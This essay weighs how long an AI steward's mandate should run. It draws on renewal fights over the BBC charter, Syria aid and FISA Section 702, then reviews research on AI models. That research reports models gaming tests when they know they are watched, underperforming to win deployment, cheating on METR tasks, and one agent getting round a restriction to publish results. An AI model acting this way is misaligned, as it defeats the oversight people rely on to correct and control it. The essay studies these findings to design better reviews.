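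This time the end date itself is in dispute. In March 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a permanent charter, which the BBC had asked for. In July she told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that each renewal puts the BBC's existence in question, which nobody would accept for the Bank of England or the National Health Service (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The Conservative MP Damian Hinds pressed her on what would change, since governments would still renegotiate the BBC's remit, structure and funding every decade. Nandy conceded that there would be no difference in practice, except that nobody would question the BBC's right to exist. Hinds replied that it wouldn't exist without funding anyway.

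The committee agreed with her. Its October 2026 report recommends a charter with no end date because, as quoted in Cooper-Fiske's *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*, reopening the question every ten years invites political interference and distracts the BBC from its work. Two campaign groups object. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) argues that ministers would keep their influence through appointments, funding and the terms of the charter, and could still pass a law to amend a permanent charter. Better Media's *BBC Charter Renewal* rejects permanence, arguing that a public body created by democratic authority should be reconsidered periodically.

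Hinds seems to underrate how much a permanent charter would change the negotiations, even with the same length of time between them. At present the BBC disappears if talks fail, so its managers have a strong reason to accept whatever ministers offer in the last months. Under a permanent charter, a failure to agree would presumably leave the old terms running, so the BBC could refuse.

Whether a mandate holder should face the pressure of renewal depends on why people want it to be able to say no. The BBC reports on the government that renews its charter, so it needs some protection from that government to report honestly. A steward that sets water quotas doesn't have this reason for protection, and the countries would want its managers to feel the pressure that Nandy wants to remove from the BBC. But renewal is disruptive in both cases, even if the arrangement stays the same.

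### Aid to Syria, six months at a time

UN agencies normally need a government's consent to bring aid into its territory. During the Syrian civil war, Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed deliveries to areas it didn't control, and in July 2014 the UN Security Council authorised agencies to cross from neighbouring countries without his permission. It approved four crossings for 180 days and then voted repeatedly on whether to renew the authority.

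| Vote | Term | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 180 days | 4 |
| Each December from 2014 to 2018 | 12 months | 4 |
| January 2020 | 6 months | 2 |
| July 2020 | 12 months | 1 |
| July 2021 | 6 months, then 6 more after a UN report | 1 |
| July 2022 | 6 months | 1 |
| January 2023 | 6 months | 1 |
| July 2023 | No agreement | 0 |

Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the authority lapsed unless the Council renewed it. Russia, Assad's ally, could therefore end it by vetoing a renewal.

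Russia let every renewal pass up to and including the one in December 2018, which extended the authority through 2019. In December 2019 Belgium, Germany and Kuwait proposed another year, and Russia and China vetoed it. On 10 January 2020, the day the authority was due to expire, the Council accepted a six-month renewal with two crossings, which was roughly what Russia had wanted. That July, Russia and China cast two more vetoes, and the Council agreed on a single crossing a day after the previous authority had expired. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a twelve-month term, and a six-month one passed two days after the deadline. The Council never restored a crossing it had dropped, and the resolutions of those years also included language Russia favoured on deliveries across the front lines from government territory and on repairing basic services.

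In July 2023 the Secretary-General and the aid agencies asked the Security Council to renew the UN's authority to deliver aid from Turkey into Syria for twelve months, and Brazil and Switzerland proposed nine as a compromise. Russia vetoed that and offered six, but only China voted with it. The authority ended, probably because Russia had concluded that it could do without it altogether. The two proposals were only three months apart, though Russia's also contained demands about sanctions.

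Each renewal deadline disrupted the work of aid agencies. Several deadlines fell in January, when people living in tents most needed fuel and blankets. Before each one, agencies had to move extra stock into Syria in case the trucks stopped. With only six months of certainty, they struggled to hire staff, sign contracts or begin longer work such as repairing water systems. After the mandate lapsed in 2023, no UN convoy used the main crossing, Bab al-Hawa, until 19 September. Convoys then returned with Assad's permission, which the Council had set out to make unnecessary. Two smaller crossings had stayed open in the meantime because he had consented to them after the February 2023 earthquakes.

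UN monitors checked the trucks, and the Secretary-General reported regularly to the Council on what they carried and who received it. But the votes were about Syrian sovereignty, sanctions and relations between the great powers, and there is little sign that a better or worse delivery record would have changed them.

Comparing the twelve-month terms with the six-month ones would be misleading for the same reason as the Roman comparison. Terms became shorter because Assad's forces had recovered much of the country and Russia was less willing to compromise. But the shorter terms then gave Russia two chances a year to extract concessions instead of one. In the river basin, an upstream country that could block renewal and would do quite well without quotas could likewise ask for concessions each time.

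### The surveillance law that keeps expiring

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same databases, and the FBI can search them. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an expiry at the end of 2012, extended it for five years, and in January 2018 renewed it for almost six. In December 2023 it added four months in the annual defence bill, and in April 2024 it renewed the law for two years.

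Congress extended the law in 2012 without changing it. The next year Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents describing the programme, and courts later released rulings on improper searches by the FBI. Each full renewal since then has come with new restrictions. The 2018 law required a court order for a narrow class of FBI searches. The 2024 law tightened the rules on who in the FBI may search for Americans and who must approve it, but also required more kinds of companies to help with collection. In 2012 members of Congress reviewed the law after more than four years but didn't yet know what to ask about, so the length of the terms doesn't explain the difference.

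An amendment to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie. House leaders had wanted a five-year term, but cut it to two years to win over Republicans who hoped that Donald Trump would be president by the next renewal and could shape it.

Trump, who was president by then, wanted a renewal but did not have the votes. Congress kept the law in force past its April expiry with short extensions. On 29 April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until April 2029, with monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, notes that the same bill barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, with seven Republicans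 among the opponents. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that attempts at another temporary extension failed in both parties. The law lapsed on 12 June.

Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. A federal court approves the programme a year at a time, and McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the agencies may go on collecting until the court's current approval runs out, even if the law lapses first. That approval expires on 17 March 2027. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, so a sudden stop would have been serious. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, but he argued for a prompt renewal in case internet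 companies began to refuse to cooperate.

The nine months of grace gave both sides time to manoeuvre. In the November 2026 elections Democrats won control of the Congress that meets in January. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes a joint letter from Clayton, the attorney general and the director of the Central Intelligence Agency urging an extension before then, because the new Congress would probably demand stronger warrant rules. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants an early extension and expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* His Senate colleague Mark Warner thinks the law can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. More than two dozen groups have asked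 Congress not to include it in one, because members would then have no separate vote on warrants, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

It is doubtful how well reviewers can assess the warrantless FISA surveillance programme. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress that over 99 percent of its searches followed the rules. An opinion article, Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, says agencies had used filtering tools to look up Americans without logging these as searches, which would leave them out of the count. The article relies on press reports of a court ruling that the government has not published, so outsiders can't check either claim. Whether a term lasts two years or six, the quality of a review is limited by the records reviewers can see.

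Section 702 works much like a steward's mandate whose existing quotas stay in force after a lapse, and the gap did no visible harm for five months. But the grace period also removed most of the pressure to decide. If the river-basin quotas continued for years after a failed renewal, the countries might argue for years too, while a system they had declined to reappoint stayed in charge.

### Disruption, leverage and depth

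The five cases compare as follows.

| Mandate | Disruption around the date | Who had leverage | Review behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Little, since the consuls were still in office | Nobody, as there was no renewal | None needed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Little | States without the weapons, but only once | A conference of under four weeks, after preparatory meetings |
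| BBC charter | About two years of uncertainty in every ten or eleven | The government | The deepest, at 18 months to two years |
| Syria aid | Emergency stockpiling, short contracts and, in 2023, a halt | Russia | Regular reports that counted for little |
| Section 702 | Little so far, because collection continued | Opponents of warrantless searches | Hearings, with important records secret |

The length of the term explains some of this. A review as deep as the BBC's would not fit in a one-year term and would fill a two-year one. Short terms also meant that the difficulties of the Syrian renewals came up more often. But a long term didn't guarantee a deep review. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had 25 years to prepare, and most of the bargaining still took place in the last few months.

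Disruption depended more on what would happen if nobody agreed to renew the mandate. When the dictator's term ended, the consuls kept governing, but the aid convoys had no fallback. If the Security Council had given the convoys a year to wind down after each lapse, a six-month term would have disrupted the agencies far less, and Russia would have gained less leverage by refusing to renew.

Leverage went mostly to whoever would suffer least from a lapse. Russia could live without cross-border aid, and Americans who oppose warrantless searches had nothing to fear from an expiry. The non-nuclear states settled for promises because a lapse would have hurt them badly. In the river basin, the countries that had kept their own hydrologists would have more leverage, whether the term was two years or ten.

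None of the five holders was far more capable than the people who renewed its mandate. Everyone could see Caesar march into Italy. Politicians and campaigners could dispute the BBC's request for a permanent charter and the letter from Clayton and his colleagues on Section 702. A superintelligence that wanted a longer term might be able to influence the decision without anyone noticing.

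## How AI models behave when they are being tested

Some AI models already behave differently when they are being tested, which could mislead developers who use the results to help decide whether to release them. A renewal would be a similar test, except that the steward would know the date years in advance. Present tests mostly last hours or days, and none of the models governs anything, but the results are still the most direct evidence on machines gaming tests. They also help a little in estimating how long people must watch a system before they can trust what they see.

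### Noticing a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers can look for it in what a model writes, including its chain of thought, the working notes that many models produce before they answer. A model may also recognize a test without writing about it, so researchers also examine its internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each model, a simple classifier trained on the internal signals could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, it would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

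Newer models seem to notice tests more often. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its testers or refused to go on about 13 percent of the time, much more often than earlier models did, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 remarked on tests significantly more often than its predecessors. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Models from other companies also notice tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card (the safety report that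 accompanies a new model) quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The firm Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal signals, and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The share was 43 percent, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

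Training can make a model more aware of being tested even when nobody intends it to. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported an example in September 2025, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined more closely in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI's o3 was going through a stretch of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, although this stretch of training included no such tests. It never wrote this in tests of engineering ability, but in both kinds of test it reasoned more and more about who might be grading or watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that such reasoning helps a model score well at almost anything, so heavy training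 may keep producing it. A steward would presumably have had far more training than o3, so the countries should expect it to think about its reviewers.

### Better behaviour, or worse

Since the steward would know when its renewal was due, the question for the countries is how much this knowledge would change its behaviour.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an extra sentence at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Like Pennsylvania's judges before a retention vote, Fable 5.2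 acted differently when facing evaluation. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. In less obvious traps, Fable 5.2 seemed to overstate its results and exploit weak graders about as much as another recent model, Opus 5.5.

A model that behaves better when tested is not necessarily being deceitful. Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test, and when Anthropic weakened the internal signals involved in that recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Even then, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. According to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a similar intervention on Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour. For a renewal, the effect matters more than the motive,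 because even an honest steward that took extra care in the tenth year of its term would give reviewers too good an impression of the first nine.

Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, reported that six models all did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in roughly matching cases from real coding work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as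 a trick.

The same thing could happen to a steward. Suppose auditors send it a fake warning from a district engineer to see whether it stops pumping. If it thinks they are testing whether a forged warning can fool it, it may keep pumping and fail the test, even though it would have stopped for a real one. The countries might then dismiss a steward that was doing its job well.

However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. A review may therefore be better at ranking two candidate stewards than at showing how far to trust either one. That would help countries choosing a replacement more than countries deciding whether to have a steward at all.

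### When the result decides the model's future

In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, a model answers questions after learning that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. This is about as close as present experiments come to a renewal, except that the model has to do badly to be deployed. During o3's training, its reasoning about the evaluation increased in this version but not in a second one, in which a score below the threshold would block deployment and the model had no reason to underperform.

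The released o3 underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8 percent of runs of the first version of the test, up from 1.7 percent late in reinforcement learning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that concern about deployment or limits on its capabilities was at least part of the reason. A model that tries to stay in service in a brief test may have no lasting wish to do so. But according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that one of its own models might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

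The o3 results fit the idea that incentives matter, but they can't show whether a ten-year renewal, as the larger prize, would lead to more gaming than a one-year renewal.

### One model, three scores

Even when reviewers catch a system cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that it isn't how long the model runs.

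GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods the task forbade. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
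| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its best rival.

The countries could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing how to score cheating before a review begins. Otherwise the steward's supporters and opponents could each choose the rule that favored their side. The countries would also need reviewers who were free to publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

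### What longer use revealed

Tests that last a few hours can miss faults that appear only over longer periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long stretches. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it got round a restriction after about an hour and posted its results on a public site, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. In another, each step could pass as acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

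OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

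This account supports watching a steward for as long as its plans take to unfold. Reviewers one year into a steward's five-year programme of canals and well closures would see only the first steps, each of which might look sensible. The account is weaker support for a long term, because OpenAI found the failures by having people watch the model at work, and it stopped the model without waiting for a scheduled review. One of the failures took only an hour. The account therefore supports a five-year term only if people can also halt the programme partway through. OpenAI is also describing its own product. It doesn't say how long the model had been in use before each failure appeared, so we can't use its account to set the length of the observation period.

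OpenAI's later post on measuring alignment says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. How long depends on how many decisions the system makes. Suppose the steward makes a serious error in one decision in a thousand, and reviewers recognise every error they examine. They must check about 3,000 decisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A steward that only set 300 quotas a year would need ten years to make that many decisions, while one that also ruled on 3,000 pumping requests a month would need one month. A busy steward could therefore produce enough evidence about routine decisions within a short term, if reviewers could check it all. But a short term might not include a drought, and no number of decisions made in wet years would show how the steward handles one.

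### Practice for the steward and for its reviewers

Reviewing a steward often might teach it to pass reviews. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how this could happen with present models. A developer catches misbehaviour in use, turns it into a test, and improves the model until it passes. Each round removes the faults people can see and may favour any they can't. In a test that gives o3 a motive to falsify a log, o3 misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs late in its reinforcement learning and in 0.7 percent by the time OpenAI released it. Its written reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or merely stopped writing such thoughts down.

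METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to escape detection. Similarly, a steward whose faults vanished after its first few reviews might have improved or might have learned what reviewers look for.

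However, OpenAI found that improving its long-running model on tests drawn from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. The danger comes mainly from training a model against the tests, which annual renewals don't require. The countries could forbid the steward's makers to train it on review findings, or keep some of the tests secret. The steward would still have to hear about its errors to correct them, so it would learn something about its reviewers each time, though a superintelligence might not need that practice to pass its reviews.

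The weakness of rare reviews is that they put more weight on a single test. One added sentence changed Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of nearly five, and the choice of scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon by much more. If the only review in ten years went wrong in one of these ways, the countries would have to live with the result for another ten. More frequent reviews would let them compare results from different methods, though repeating the same flawed test every year would help little.

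OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A team that reviewed an upgradable steward once a decade would start each review with outdated tests and few people who had run the previous ones. Records of ordinary work don't go out of date in the same way, and they may be less distorted by models' awareness of being tested. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test runs but only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases. Surprise audits of past decisions, which also suit the inspection models, would use these records. The records would be more distorted if the steward treated every decision as one that an auditor might later read.

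Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the interval between reviews, but a crude one is possible with current models. Researchers could give many copies of a model the same week-long job, review some copies every few hours and others only at the end, and let only the final result decide which copies continued. They could compare the copies' behavior using records that the reviewers never saw. This would show whether more frequent reviews improve the copies' behavior or only their review results, at least over a week.

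## How fast AI changes and how fast people can review it

How soon a test of a steward would go out of date depends on how fast AI changes, which researchers have tried to measure directly. The pace of review is harder to measure, and the best evidence is a few cases with known dates.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of pace is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete 50 percent of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is estimated. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. METR struggled to estimate the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

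In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. On the same day it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its current tasks are too short to find the limits of such models. The lengths of its existing long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

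On 20 November, METR published a newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgment.

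### What a doubling time does to a term

The estimated doubling time of AI's time horizon depends on where the trend starts. METR's January figures are 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A common middle estimate is four months. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during a term if each rate held.

| Doubling time | One-year term | Four-year term |
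|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | about 170 times |
| 131 days | 7 times | about 2,300 times |
| Four months | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | about 90,000 times |

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a one-year term and twelve times in a four-year term. A system that began with a 16-hour horizon would reach about 130 hours after one year, or three weeks of a person's work, and about 65,000 hours after four years, or more than thirty years of full-time work. It is hard to say what a single task of that length would be, or how anyone would test for it.

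The assumed doubling time matters far more for a four-year term than for a one-year term. The fastest and slowest rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of about five after one year and about 500 after four. Countries that were quite wrong about the pace of AI could still have a rough idea of what they would be reviewing after one year, but they would have very little idea of what they would be reviewing after four.

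In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent six months earlier. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share doubled nearly five times in half a year, but it cannot pass 100 percent, so it can double fewer than two more times. It is therefore a poor guide to future pace, though it does show who is doing the work. If the river-basin treaty allowed upgrades, reviewers might have to examine a system that its predecessors had largely designed.

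According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, researchers METR sent into Anthropic found that the company's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double 5.7 times in a one-year term, instead of three times at the old four-month rate. That is about 50-fold growth instead of 8-fold.

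### Whether the trend will hold

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time also changed when METR moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software, with the estimate for the period since 2024 falling from 109 days to 89.

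Benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside two AI companies on how often agents succeed at the research tasks staff give them. At Google, agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after Naam adjusts for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 to 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

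If the growth rates were the same, a 40-fold gap would close in less than two years at a four-month doubling, so the slower growth is the more important part of Naam's argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) casts some doubt on that slower growth. It estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October, when they also completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents therefore did better on long tasks in October than on tasks half that length in March, which suggests a doubling time of seven months or less. This holds only if staff gave the agents comparable work in both months, and only for fairly low success rates. The slow growth Naam describes is at an 80 percent success rate, which a government would care about more.

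Exponential trends also run into limits. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which the curves flatten, perhaps because energy or chips run short, though the company considers this unlikely. Companies may also have gained a temporary boost by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and that boost should fade once that training takes up a large share of the budget.

### Why the trend doesn't measure a steward's errors

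Even if the trend held perfectly, the countries could not use it to work out the rates of error and harm that the inspection formula requires, because the time horizon measures only how often a model succeeds at self-contained tasks that a computer can mark.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways these tasks differ from real ones, which METR itself acknowledges. The tasks involve no other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. A steward managing a river basin would have to deal with other agents, limited resources and penalties for mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and no evidence of reliability, and it would be unacceptable in a steward setting quotas.

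The November update gives some reason to think that models' judgment will lag behind their other abilities. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check success quickly, as in coding and mathematics, and nobody can check that quickly whether a water quota is wise.

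A more capable steward might make fewer errors, but the countries might then trust it with larger decisions, so each error would do more harm. Total harm could therefore rise or fall as the steward's time horizon gets longer.

The time horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, not how fast it works. On speed, METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. In the inspection model, doubling the steward's speed halves the best term. A 4,096-fold rise in the horizon is therefore no reason to make the term 4,096 times shorter.

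### A century in a decade, or a slowdown

The basin could also change faster, whatever happened to the steward. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Their main reason is that AI systems' total research effort is growing far faster than human scientists'. Once AI can do the scientists' work, the combined effort should jump, and they think the jump could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year term would contain forty years' worth of change, and leaders would have about 31 hours to deal with a crisis that once took thirteen days.

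This forecast depends partly on whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues found in a September 2026 paper that each improvement does not yet lead to enough further improvement to sustain the acceleration by itself. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Spending cannot keep accelerating for long. The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

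Other forecasters moved the opposite way after METR's study of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. The article adds that most people who fear such an event still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks it is equally bad for a plan to work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 or only if they don't.

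A useful test of a treaty's term is to ask what happens if the forecast behind it is wrong. Suppose the countries chose a ten-year term because they expected AI progress to slow down. If it didn't, the steward might be several generations old, or unrecognisable, before anyone had to vote on it. If they chose a three-month term because they expected an explosion in AI progress and none came, they would disrupt the basin four times a year for no good reason. The short term is the easier mistake to notice and correct.

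### Two incidents, day by day

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, and could not have begun a review before then. A hearing followed on 6 October, 26 days after the government found out and 110 days after the event.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and full reports appeared on 26 August, 44 days after it ended. METR's *Featured Research* lists an independent investigation by METR under that date. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute reviewing each would need nearly seven months of full-time work, so a review this fast needs either a large team or software that does much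 of the reading.

In the Hugging Face case, most of the time went to working out what had happened, while in the Medicare case, most of it passed before the government heard that anything was wrong. A government overseeing a steward could face both delays, one after the other. These are only two incidents, and both became public. Nobody can yet measure how long an undiscovered error will take to find, so cases like these probably make discovery look faster than it is.

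### How long outside reviewers take

METR's time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one or two weeks. In theory, the roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day. The rest of the time is spent setting up the model, fixing broken tasks and software, and checking by hand whether the model cheated. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, used five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary.

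Reviews of the companies' safety reports have taken longer. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic produced a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), which had seen an unredacted version, published its review 29 days later, on 12 March. Its review of another February report from Anthropic, on the risks of automated research, came out on 8 May. METR (2026) concluded that this report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of staff. People could have relied on the report for ten to fourteen weeks before the review came out.

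The longest gap followed Anthropic's August report, which covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared 113 days later, on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer internal models, one in August or September and one in September or October. If a review of a river-basin steward took as long, it might be accurate but describe a steward that was no longer in service.

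These gaps include time reviewers spent on other work and time companies spent checking the drafts, but a country that needed a verdict would still have to wait the full time.

### Votes, inquiries and treaties

After a reviewer reports, somebody still has to make a renewal decision that the public will accept. Some constitutions set minimum times for public votes. France must hold a general election 20 to 40 days after the president dissolves the National Assembly, and Australia must hold a referendum two to six months after parliament passes the proposal.

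Legislative inquiries have no such timetable. The US Senate set up its Watergate committee in February 1973 and received the final report in June 1974, nearly 17 months later. Congress investigated the Iran-Contra affair, the secret sale of arms to Iran, from January to November 1987. Both were large inquiries into officials who had reason to hide things. An inquiry into a steward that broadly tried to serve its mandate might be quicker, but the records would be far harder to follow.

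Treaty talks are usually slower still, and Intelsat's took 27 months just to reach an agreed text. Governments moved much faster after the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986. Experts spent about four weeks that summer drafting a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents promptly, and governments adopted it on 26 September. They were able to act quickly because the accident had alarmed them all and they had guidelines to start from, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1985.

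The table compares these times with the four-month doubling. The cases are not a representative sample, and growth in the time horizon is only a rough sign of how much a steward might change in the meantime.

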